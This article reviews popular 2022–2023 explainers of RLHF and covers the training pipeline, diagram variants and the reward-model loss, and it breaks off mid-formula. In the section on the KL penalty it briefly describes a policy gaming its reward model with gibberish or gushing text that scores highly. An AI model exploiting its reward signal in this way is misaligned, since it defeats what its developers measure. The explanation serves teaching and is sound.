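# Popular explainers of RLHF after ChatGPT, 2022–2023: the pipeline they taught and what they said about reward-model failure

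## What is RLHF, and which posts explained it after ChatGPT?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the method to Atari games in 2017, and from 2019 researchers at OpenAI used it on language models, including to summarise Reddit posts. It became widely known only after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and named RLHF as part of its training.

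OpenAI published no paper on ChatGPT. In the year after its release, a small group of engineers, researchers and teachers wrote blog posts explaining reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a general technical audience. Nathan Lambert co-wrote the earliest of these posts. Lambert later called RLHF "an important technical and storytelling tool" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

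### One prompt, from base model to chatbot

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (often about 50,000) a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first create a *base model* by training it solely to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web.

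A base model given the prompt "How do I make pizza?" may produce a recipe. It may also produce a paragraph on why so many people ask, or more questions, such as "How do I make pasta? How do I make bread?", because web pages contain lists of questions. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) observed in a note on RLHF that all of these are valid continuations of a question. Careful wording of the prompt can draw out the useful one, but this works poorly for people who just want to ask something.

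*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) deals with this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, such as a list of ingredients and six steps for the pizza question. Developers then continue training the model on these pairs with the same next-token objective. The dataset is much smaller than before because people have to write it. Wolfe, in *The Story of RLHF*, reports a little over 13,000 pairs for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model the explainers drew on most.

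After SFT the model usually answers the pizza question, but some of its answers are better than others, so developers have it generate several. One gives quantities, a resting time for the dough and an oven temperature, another leaves out the yeast, and a third is a suggestion to order in. A labeler, a person the developer pays to judge text, ranks the three answers. The ranking yields three records of the form "for this prompt, this answer beat that one", which are called *comparison data*. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Sebastian Raschka calculates in Ahead of AI's *LLM Training* that four ranked answers make six pairs. Nine make 36, so ranking the answers to one prompt can produce a lot of data.

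Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that labelers rank responses rather than scoring each one directly because people differ in their values and in how they use a scale, which makes the scores uncalibrated and noisy.

The *reward model* turns the labelers' choices into numbers. Developers usually build it by copying the language model and replacing the final layer, which assigns probabilities to tokens, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it until it tends to give the winner of each pair a higher number than the loser. After that, it can score answers that no labeler has read. It might give the full recipe 3.0 and the recipe without yeast 1.2. The rest of training uses these scores in place of the labelers' judgments, so a person doesn't have to read each answer.

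The last stage uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, each action is the choice of a token, and the reward model scores the answer once, when it is complete.

*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, converts that score into a change to the model's parameters. Alongside the policy, developers train an estimator that predicts the score an answer is likely to earn. PPO makes the tokens in the pizza answer more probable if it scores higher than the estimate, and less probable if it scores lower. PPO also discourages large updates to the policy, because they can destabilise learning. The updated policy then generates the next batch of answers,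 since PPO learns only from text that the current version has produced.

One more part keeps this process from running off course. The comparison data covers a tiny fraction of possible text, and outside that fraction the reward model may score some strings highly for no good reason. The *KL penalty* makes it costly for the policy to drift towards them. Its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference model. Each time the policy generates an answer, they run the same text through the reference model and compare the probabilities. PPO then works with this quantity:

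reward = score − β × log(P_policy / P_reference)

Here the score is the reward model's output, the two P's are the probabilities the policy and the reference model assign to the answer, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that β is 0.1 and the full recipe scores 3.0. The policy has become somewhat more likely to produce the recipe than the reference model is, so the logarithm is 2 and the reward is 3.0 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8. Now suppose the policy produces "Pizza! Wonderful, perfect, delicious pizza, thank you!", to which the reward model, through some quirk, gives 5.0. The reference model would almost never produce that line, so the logarithm is large, say 40, and the reward drops to 5.0 − 0.1 × 40 = 1.0, below the recipe's. The Hugging Face post warned that without the penalty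 the policy can start generating gibberish that fools the reward model.

The KL penalty is separate from PPO's restraint, though newcomers easily confuse the two. PPO restrains how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, but many small updates could still carry it far from where it started. The KL penalty is based on the policy's distance from a fixed reference model throughout the run.

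Wolfe reports that InstructGPT used 40 labelers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the PPO stage. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, a base model more than a hundred times larger. AssemblyAI's *How ChatGPT actually works* explains that developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, training a new reward model on them and running PPO again.

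The explainers use different names for the same things. Hugging Face's post often uses the term "preference model" for the reward model. Goldberg calls SFT "learning from demonstrations" or "instruction tuning", and Raschka calls everything after SFT "alignment".

### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, a figure Ramponi cites in *The Full Story of Large Language Models and RLHF* (2023). Many of them wanted to know what separated it from earlier language models, and RLHF was the obvious candidate. In the preface to the Manning edition of his book, Lambert calls RLHF "the crucial added technique" that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

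OpenAI published only a short account of how it trained ChatGPT. AssemblyAI's post quotes the key statement, that ChatGPT used "the same methods as InstructGPT" with slight differences in how OpenAI collected the data. The best description of ChatGPT's training available in December 2022 was the InstructGPT paper, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had released that March. It was written for specialists and described a different model.

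The explainers use InstructGPT's training process to describe ChatGPT's, some more openly than others. AssemblyAI's post notes that its account follows the InstructGPT paper and that OpenAI had released no exact figures for ChatGPT. It still puts ChatGPT's hand-written training examples at 12,000 to 15,000, "presumably", and guesses that OpenAI started from a model called text-davinci-003. Late in 2023, Raschka could still write only that people widely considered the InstructGPT process to be the approach behind ChatGPT. Relying on InstructGPT was safe for the general shape of the method, which OpenAI had confirmed, but figures such as "40 labelers" and "33,000 prompts" describe InstructGPT and may not hold for ChatGPT.

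Other companies were no more open about RLHF. In Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works*, Lambert wrote that Google "very carefully hid" its use of RLHF for its chatbot Bard. He adopted that wording after someone pointed him to a line in Google's report. Seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, he wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* that nobody had yet produced a fully open-source replication of ChatGPT's fine-tuning.

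### The posts in order of publication

In December 2022, Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla published a post on RLHF for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets and maintains open-source software for training models. On December 13, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the company hosted a lecture that expanded on the post. They begin the post by asking ChatGPT to explain RLHF, judge that it "does surprisingly well", and offer to fill the gaps. They write for programmers who already know some machine learning. They cover pretraining in a short paragraph with a link, and mostly refer readers to existing guides for how PPO works. They aim to break a process that involves several models into steps and show which model feeds which.

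Lambert, the lead author, was new to RLHF when he wrote the piece. In a later reading list, Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024*, he describes it as the one he "learned the topic with". He credited Castricato with most of the information in it when introducing him as a guest on the Interconnects podcast.

Hugging Face also had an interest in the subject. The post's section on open-source tools starts with TRL, a library for fine-tuning models with PPO in Hugging Face's software ecosystem, and then covers TRLX, a fork of TRL by CarperAI. Lambert lists TRL among the projects he worked on. The tools section reads a little like a product page (it calls TRLX's interface "production-ready"), but the description of the method draws on published papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, so readers could check it.

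The text has changed slightly since 2022. Its reading list now includes Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and the acknowledgements thank Igor Kotenkov for spotting a technical error in the description and diagram of the KL penalty.

AssemblyAI's "How ChatGPT actually works" came out the same month. Its entry in Plushcap, Matt Makai's index of company blogs, gives the date as 23 December 2022 and the author as Marco Ramponi, who was a developer educator at AssemblyAI, a company that builds speech-recognition models. His post is less demanding than Hugging Face's. He first distinguishes a model's capability from its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want from it, and then explains what it means to predict the word after "The cat sat on the" before turning to RLHF. He is explaining one product, ChatGPT, while the Hugging Face post explains a technique that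 several laboratories were using.

Goldberg posted his note, dated April 2023, as a plain page on GitHub's site for sharing snippets, and he tells readers who know the background to skip it. He had wondered why anyone needed reinforcement learning when supervised training on good answers seemed enough. He says most of his answer repeats, "in more words", an argument from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI.

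Chip Huyen, who writes about machine-learning engineering, published "RLHF" on 2 May 2023. The post assumes no specialised knowledge of language processing or reinforcement learning. It explains the goal of each training phase, then the intuition and the mathematics, so readers can skip the formulas and still follow the next phase. Of the posts that set out to teach the whole pipeline, Huyen's writes out the training objectives most fully. It also brought Goldberg's arguments to more readers by summarising them in a side note.

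A day later AssemblyAI published Ramponi's "The Full Story of Large Language Models and RLHF", the most elementary of the group. Ramponi promises to assume no technical knowledge of AI, and explains neural networks, the transformer architecture and the growth in model size before human feedback.

By the summer of 2023, the basic pipeline was familiar enough that writers could assume readers knew it. Lambert's "How RLHF actually works" appeared on 21 June 2023 in Interconnects, his reader-supported newsletter. He wrote it because people kept asking him why RLHF works, and until the week before, his answer had been "no one knows". He argues from his own experience of labelling batches of preference data every few months, which he describes as reading two coherent, multi-paragraph answers and choosing between them, usually on style. He also checked his picture with "a couple of people at the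 often-named companies", who told him it was right. This gives his account some support, though the sources are anonymous and confirmed only a general view, without any figures. He later moved to the Allen Institute for AI, where he was a research scientist, according to the Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 791* (2024).

Sources disagree on the date of Ramponi's third piece, *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works (And How Things May Go Wrong)* (2023). AssemblyAI's site dates it 3 April 2023, but it discusses LIMA, a model that Meta researchers described in May of that year. Plushcap gives the date as 3 August 2023. An AssemblyAI list of Ramponi's posts, newest first, starts with his May explainer and omits this piece, which also suggests a later date. August is much more likely, unless AssemblyAI published a shorter version in April and later rewrote it. The date matters for judging what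 Ramponi could have known when he wrote the piece. He addressed it to "a broad audience" and gave about half of it to the limits of the method, a much larger share than in his December post.

Raschka wrote "LLM Training: RLHF and Its Alternatives" in the second half of 2023, after the release of Llama 2. The post cites a paper from October, but in a section he planned to keep updating, so the first version may be slightly older. It appeared in Ahead of AI, a newsletter he calls a personal passion project and supports by asking readers to consider buying his books. The post is a step-by-step reference for people who follow AI research or his tutorials. Unlike the writers of December 2022, Raschka had a second detailed recipe to draw on, because Meta had described how it applied RLHF to Llama 2. He could compare that recipe with InstructGPT's and point out the differences, including Llama 2's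 use of two reward models instead of one.

Cameron Wolfe's "The Story of RLHF" is the latest of the group. It cites preprints from October 2023, so it came out that month at the earliest, and possibly just after ChatGPT's first year. Wolfe was Director of AI at Rebuy, an e-commerce software company, and also wrote the newsletter Deep (Learning) Focus. He assumes a basic understanding of reinforcement learning, which his earlier posts covered. Unlike Raschka, who describes the procedure, Wolfe tells its history. He starts with the older practice of scoring a summary by counting the words it shares with a human-written one, then follows the research from the Reddit summaries through InstructGPT to the variants of 2023.

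These writers all worked outside OpenAI and learned about ChatGPT from papers, talks and conversations. Their commercial ties were mostly to related businesses. Hugging Face had the closest connection to the subject, because its writers recommended software that performs RLHF.

### How widely people read them

Few figures exist for how many people read these posts, and none of the posts displays a reader count. Hugging Face's post includes a ready-made academic citation, "Lambert, et al.", which suggests that its authors expected researchers to cite it.

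Makai's index records the points that two of Ramponi's pieces received on Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote on links. *How ChatGPT actually works*, from December 2022, has 4, and *The Full Story of Large Language Models and RLHF*, from May 2023, has 108. Ramponi wrote both for the same company and on overlapping subjects, so the gap may be partly due to the later piece's broader scope or to the larger public that ChatGPT had by then. Luck also plays a part, because a link's score depends heavily on who sees it in the first hours. The points also leave out readers who arrived through a search engine, who could be most of the readers of the December post.

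Recommendations from specialists are the other evidence of which explainers were popular. Lambert's list of early 2024 includes the Hugging Face post, which he co-wrote ("still a good introduction"), Ramponi's piece on how things may go wrong, and Huyen's post, which he noted had come to him as a "multiple recommendation". Lambert warned that the list leaned towards his own work, so the inclusion of Huyen and Ramponi is better evidence than that of Hugging Face. He said he compiled the list because he still found very few resources for people who wanted to go deeper, apart from research papers, which he called "often confusing".

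## What pipeline diagram did the posts teach, and where did it come from?

OpenAI researchers drew the three-step diagram to summarise how they trained InstructGPT. Some explainers reprinted it, while others redrew it, added a step or changed the numbering. As a result, "step 2" means the reward model in one post and supervised fine-tuning in another.

### The InstructGPT diagram, box by box

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) presents its method in three columns, read from top to bottom.

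The first column covers supervised fine-tuning. In the top box, OpenAI draws a prompt from its dataset, in this example a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In the next box, a labeler writes a good answer. In the last box, OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-3 on such pairs of prompts and answers.

The second column covers the reward model. The moon landing prompt appears again, now with four answers from OpenAI's models in boxes marked A to D. A labeler ranks them from best to worst, here with D first, C second, and A and B tied. OpenAI then trains the reward model on the rankings.

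The third column covers reinforcement learning. OpenAI samples a new prompt, a request for a story about frogs. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO uses the score to update the policy. Blue arrows throughout the diagram mark data used to train a model.

The layout clearly shows the division of labour. People write answers in the first column and rank answers in the second. No people appear in the third, because the reward model scores the answers instead.

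### From Reddit summaries to ChatGPT

Ouyang, Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano had worked on OpenAI's project to summarise Reddit posts before they co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) included its own three-part diagram, in which OpenAI collects human comparisons of summaries, trains a reward model on them, and optimises a policy against the reward model with PPO. The last column is almost the same as InstructGPT's, with a Reddit post in place of the prompt and a summary in place of the answer.

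The two diagrams differ in how they treat supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues did it before step 1 and didn't number it as a step. They could use Reddit posts as examples, since users often end a long post with their own short summary, and 123,169 such posts passed the filters. No comparable collection existed for general instructions, so OpenAI paid labelers to write answers. That extra work may be why fine-tuning got its own column in the 2022 diagram. Ouyang and colleagues still had only three steps because they combined collecting comparisons and training the reward model into one.

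The separate steps also reflect a change in how OpenAI gathered feedback. In a 2019 project, its researchers had collected human judgements while the policy was training. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent large batches of comparisons to labelers, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and then sent another batch. Work done in batches is easy to draw as a sequence, but the diagram simplified the process. The researchers acknowledged that they had not repeated the three steps exactly and had changed their data collection and training as the labels accumulated.

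On 27 January 2022, before the InstructGPT paper came out, OpenAI published a three-step diagram for InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. It used the same scheme that November in the announcement of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). The announcement's text gives details that the diagram omits. It says that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult model-written suggestions. For the comparison data, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. OpenAI said it had gone through "several iterations of this process".

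### How the posts numbered the steps

The explainers kept the number three but disagreed about what to count. The table sets their schemes beside OpenAI's two.

| Source | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Collect comparisons (SFT comes earlier) | Train the reward model | Optimize the policy with PPO | All three steps |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | SFT | Collect comparisons and train the reward model | Optimize the policy with PPO | Steps 2 and 3, according to the text |
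| Hugging Face, December 2022 | Pretraining, with SFT optional | Collect comparisons and train the reward model | Reinforcement learning | The reward model and policy, as an option |
| AssemblyAI, December 2022 | SFT | Collect comparisons and train the reward model | PPO | Steps 2 and 3 |
| Huyen, May 2023 | Pretraining | SFT | RLHF, made up of the reward model and PPO | Nothing in the overview |
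| Ahead of AI, 2023, full training | Pretraining | SFT | Alignment | Nothing in the list |
| Ahead of AI, 2023, RLHF only | SFT | Train the reward model | PPO | Nothing in the list, but Llama 2's training repeats |

Both of OpenAI's diagrams start with an existing base model and leave out pretraining. Including it shows readers how small the later phases are by comparison. OpenAI estimated that the whole InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data that went into pretraining, and Huyen attributes 98% of the total to pretraining. She also gives a typical amount of data for each phase, such as trillions of tokens for pretraining and 10,000 to 100,000 example answers for SFT.

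Hugging Face's list has the opposite weakness: it makes SFT look minor. The post describes SFT as optional and unnecessary for understanding RLHF. The method can work without it, and Huyen also notes that developers can skip it, but she adds that using every phase gives the best results in practice. InstructGPT's later phases were built on SFT. OpenAI started both the policy and the reward model from fine-tuned models, and used the fine-tuned model as the reference for the KL penalty. Lambert, the lead author of the Hugging Face post, soon gave SFT more weight. His tutorial at a machine-learning conference in July 2023 still had three phases, but the first was now a base model already tuned to follow instructions.

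Raschka nests one list inside another in *LLM Training*. The outer list covers how a chatbot is made, from pretraining onwards, and the inner list follows InstructGPT. He warns readers that SFT is step 2 of the outer list and step 1 of the inner. This is the most complete of the schemes, but readers have to keep track of which list a step number belongs to.

AssemblyAI's post, by Ramponi, follows OpenAI most closely. Its explanation of how the process repeats matches a sentence in the InstructGPT paper almost word for word. Readers who went on to the paper would find the same steps. Those steps don't cover pretraining, which Ramponi explains earlier in the post.

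The numbering also affects which steps count as RLHF. Huyen starts RLHF after SFT, Raschka's inner list makes SFT its first step, and Hugging Face's list includes pretraining as well. This matters when someone credits RLHF with an improvement. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Under Raschka's definition, that is a result of RLHF, but part of it belongs to SFT under Huyen's, which makes the paper's comparison with a model that had only SFT the fairer test.

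### What the boxes leave out

The arrows in the InstructGPT diagram run in one direction, although developers can return from step 3 to step 2 with new comparisons. The one-way drawing fits InstructGPT fairly well, because most of its comparison data came from models that had only been through SFT. It fits ChatGPT less well, given the several iterations OpenAI reported, and it fits Llama 2 even less. Ahead of AI describes how Meta produced five successive versions of Llama 2, updating the reward models as it went.

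AssemblyAI's post covers the loop before explaining any of the steps. Hugging Face presents it at the end as an option, and claims that collecting this kind of data works only for dialogue systems with "an engaged user base". That claim was already too narrow in 2022, because Stiennon and colleagues had no chatbot or public users in 2020 when they paid labelers to compare summaries from their current policy.

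There is also a second loop behind the first box. Most of the prompts OpenAI drew from its dataset came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone and released in January 2021. Labelers had to write the prompts for training that earlier model themselves, because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. The first two columns overlap too, since Ouyang and colleagues used scores from the second column's reward model to choose which version of the first column's SFT model to keep.

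The third column also understates the hardware that PPO needs. It shows the policy and the reward model, but a run also uses a frozen reference model and a value function, which estimates the likely score. For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each. The reward model and the value function, which OpenAI started from a copy of the reward model, had 6 billion each. The total was 362 billion parameters, about twice the policy's size. In the Reddit project, where all four models were the same size, the total was four times the policy's size.

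Hugging Face's figure for the last step explains the KL penalty better than OpenAI's because it includes the reference model, but it still omits the value function. AssemblyAI's post mentions both in its text. These omissions matter little to a general reader, but a programmer planning to run PPO would need to know about all four models (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function).

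The diagrams also don't show how often the reward model is wrong. In the InstructGPT drawing, an answer goes in and a reward comes out. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often their reward models could predict which of two answers a labeler would prefer. The models were right 72.4% of the time for labelers whose judgements they had trained on and 69.6% for other labelers, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. The models were still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs, and PPO treats every score as correct. Lambert told his tutorial audience in 2023 that agreement was often only 65–75%, so these figures were typical.

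OpenAI's diagram has no box for testing the finished model, though the InstructGPT team did a lot of it. Labelers judged answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, and the researchers ran the models on public benchmarks. After RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several benchmark tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating from French to English. The researchers reduced these declines by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the PPO stage. The models they named InstructGPT include this change, but the diagram doesn't show it. Ramponi describes both the testing and the change in a section on evaluation, and Huyen includes the pretraining text in her formula for the final stage.

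### The errors in Hugging Face's figure

Hugging Face's figure for reinforcement learning spread widely, but it has a fault that the writers point out themselves. It shows a prompt beginning "A dog is..." going to two models. The reference model appears to complete it with "a furry mammal", and the policy with "man's best friend". An arrow leads from each answer to the KL penalty, which wrongly suggests that the penalty is calculated by comparing the two sentences.

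In fact, only the policy writes text. The KL penalty compares the probabilities the two models assign to the same text, here "man's best friend", so it can't use two different answers. Hugging Face explains this in a "technical detail note" under the figure but did not change the drawing.

The post's acknowledgements do not describe or date Igor Kotenkov's correction to the KL term, so it is hard to know how many people learned the earlier version. The post still mistakenly says that developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling from both models' distributions, which contradicts its own note. The estimate needs samples only from the policy.

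That October, Cho (2023) reprinted the figure without the note in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a set of notes for a university course. Cho correctly writes beside it that the tuned model's output goes to the original model, but a student who looked only at the figure could still get the wrong idea.

### The Shoggoth with a smiley face

After her overview of the three phases, Huyen jokes that "if you squint", the diagram looks like the "Shoggoth with Smiley Face", a drawing then popular online. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters covered in eyes in H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. An ancient civilisation bred them as servants, and they rebelled. In Huyen's comparison, the pretrained model is an "untamed monster" because its training text includes clickbait, propaganda and conspiracy theories. SFT makes the monster "somewhat socially acceptable",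 and RLHF then gives it a smiley face so that a company can offer it to customers.

The drawing was only four months old. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* dates the first version to 30 December 2022. A Twitter user had written that people could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and that they had modified it "to be understandable". Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a rough sketch of two matching monsters, one labelled "GPT-3" and the other, with a small smiling mask, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF".

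Huyen used a more detailed version, posted by @anthrupad on 5 February 2023, that labels each stage of training. The monster's body is labelled "unsupervised learning" (meaning pretraining), a human face emerging from it "supervised fine-tuning", and a yellow smiley "RLHF (cherry on top)". Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, connect the cherry to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which unsupervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry.

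Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts about shoggoths and AI. In their view, the February version turned the drawing from an in-joke into a teaching aid. They report that Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used it in March 2023 to explain the stages of training in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. Podcasts and blog posts on RLHF then used it too. The drawing was already in use as a training diagram when Huyen's post appeared in May.

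The picture of a monster with a smiley face correctly shows how much the base model contributes, which OpenAI's diagram leaves out. The monster takes up nearly the whole picture and the smiley very little, much as pretraining used most of the compute and the later training used little. OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and has limited power to add new ones.

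The mask is more misleading. Removing a mask leaves its wearer unchanged, but PPO changes the model's own parameters, and no separate part contains the good behavior. The benchmark losses in the InstructGPT paper are evidence of this, since RLHF would not have made the model worse at translating French if it had only covered the surface.

The drawing also implies that a base model has a true, hostile character. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, slides for his later course on post-training, Lambert recounts a March 2023 debate about this on the forum LessWrong. One participant asked whether there was any real identity behind the mask, or only a pile of masks. Another, Gwern, answered that masks do not compute anything, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Lambert leaves the question open.

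Huyen uses the monster to stand for unfiltered internet text and the smiley for customer service. This is a milder claim than the one in Know Your Meme's entry, which says the mask hides the "true powers" of the AI. But her readers saw the same picture, and they couldn't tell from the joke that a mask is a poor model of fine-tuning.

### How much of the picture came from OpenAI

The core of the diagram came from OpenAI. Its researchers chose the three steps, their order and most of their names, and published them in a blog post, a paper and a product announcement before the first explainer came out. Huyen reprints the InstructGPT diagram and calls it "great". Ahead of AI credits the InstructGPT paper with popularizing the procedure. Raschka traces the three steps to Stiennon and colleagues, which is right for the reward model and PPO but not for making SFT the first step.

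Hugging Face, Huyen and Raschka all added pretraining before those steps, which turned a diagram of one method into an outline of how to make a chatbot. Hugging Face also drew something OpenAI had not, a detailed view of the reinforcement learning step that includes the reference model.

Cho's notes draw on nearly all the candidates, so they offer a small test of which pictures lasted. Cho used OpenAI's diagram for the overview of RLHF, Hugging Face's figures for reward-model training and reinforcement learning, and Huyen's formulas. The Shoggoth is on the first page. One set of notes cannot establish what most readers saw, but the choice of overview makes sense because OpenAI's diagram was already a clear enough summary, and Cho needed the posts for the details of each step.

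Other writers also relied on the posts to explain RLHF. Know Your Meme's entry on the Shoggoth cites Hugging Face's post for its account of RLHF. Goujon and Ricci refer readers who want a fuller presentation to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT and the Hugging Face post.

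## How do the posts explain the reward model, and are the details right?

In the three-step diagram, the reward model is a box that takes an answer and outputs a number. Chip Huyen's post explains most fully where that number comes from. She calls this "the trippy part" because labelers only choose between answers, yet the model trained on their choices can score any single answer. Her formulas match those in the InstructGPT paper, but some of her figures don't, and Hugging Face and AssemblyAI made other mistakes.

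### From choices to scores

Huyen illustrates comparison data with an example from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published. The prompt is a question about how to get a dog high. The winning answer is "I'm not sure what you mean by that", and the losing answer is that a dog should experience the world sober. Huyen prefers the losing answer and remarks that no single formula can capture preferences this varied.

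The reward model scores the two answers separately. In Huyen's notation, x is the prompt, y_w the winning answer and y_l the losing one. The reward model is r_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The winner's score is s_w = r_θ(x, y_w) and the loser's is s_l = r_θ(x, y_l). Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the dataset:

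loss = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

The logarithm is natural, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here d is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, so σ(d) is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as d grows.

Suppose the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss, −log 0.69, is about 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −0.8, σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, and the loss rises to about 1.17.

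After each batch, training changes θ to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's. Each pair's effect is scaled by 1 − σ(s_w − s_l), which is 0.31 for the correctly ordered pair, 0.69 for the reversed one, and 0.02 for a pair that the model already orders correctly by 4 points. The pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right therefore affect training most.

### The Bradley–Terry assumption

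Huyen plots the loss and explains its shape, but she does not say where the formula comes from. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model (1952), and Lambert derives it in his textbook. In that model, each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p = e^r, where r can be any number, makes that probability σ(r_i − r_j).

The 0.69 in the example means the model predicts that a labeler will choose the first answer 69% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. Minimising it means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

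Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) writes the same loss in a different form, log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), which also gives 0.37 for scores of 1.2 and 0.4. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still calls this loss the default for training reward models on pairs.

Huyen's short description, that the aim is "to maximize the difference in score" between winner and loser, is true only of one pair on its own. If 69 out of 100 labelers prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss under the probability model is lowest when A's score is 0.8 higher than B's. A larger lead would raise the loss on the 31 dissenting choices by more than it lowered the loss on the other 69. Ouyang and colleagues correctly describe the gap as the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other.

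A student who takes Huyen's description literally could misread the scores, because a large gap between two answers means that labelers agree on which is better, not that they think it is much better. An answer that nearly everyone finds slightly better gets a large lead, while one that 60% find far better and 40% find worse leads by only about 0.4. OpenAI and Anthropic also discarded some evidence about how strong preferences were. OpenAI dropped ties. Anthropic's labelers could mark the strength of a preference, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

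The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the loss stays the same. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a separate set of examples before comparing models. DeepMind partly addressed the case where all the answers to a prompt are poor. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), its paper on the chatbot Sparrow, raters could mark every option as bad, and training then added an imaginary answer with a score of zero to the options.

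*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. The model assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It also assumes that one number per answer can describe these preferences, and that only the difference between two numbers matters. Finally, it treats each comparison as independent and unaffected by who made it. The guide adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. Huyen's dog example suggests how the last one can fail, since she would have chosen the answer recorded as the loser.

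In an example from Bai and colleagues, the reward model scores answer A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C. Both gaps are accurate, so people choose the higher-scoring answer in each pair 88% of the time. A's 4-point lead over C then implies that people would choose A over C 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues would expect the true figure to be lower.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if the assumptions fail and no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. Two teams could use the same labelers and prompts but get different reward models because their language models wrote different answers.

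Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend the method by arguing that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not quite enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. The penalty is subtracted from the score, so the size of the gap between two answers' scores can determine which one ranks higher after the subtraction.

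Some evidence suggests that the gaps between scores were meaningful in practice. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward models predicted the labeler's choice at each size of gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons came very close to the Bradley–Terry curve, and those also trained on harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The test used answers similar to those in training. They also wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. They did so for simplicity and because earlier work had, and suggested that punishing bad answers more heavily might work better.

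### The full objective

Huyen then gives the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. Its first part is the reward with the KL penalty from the pizza example, and the part with γ is an addition. In slightly simplified notation, the whole is:

objective = E[ RM(x, y) − β log( LLM_RL(y|x) / LLM_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log LLM_RL(x_pretrain) ]

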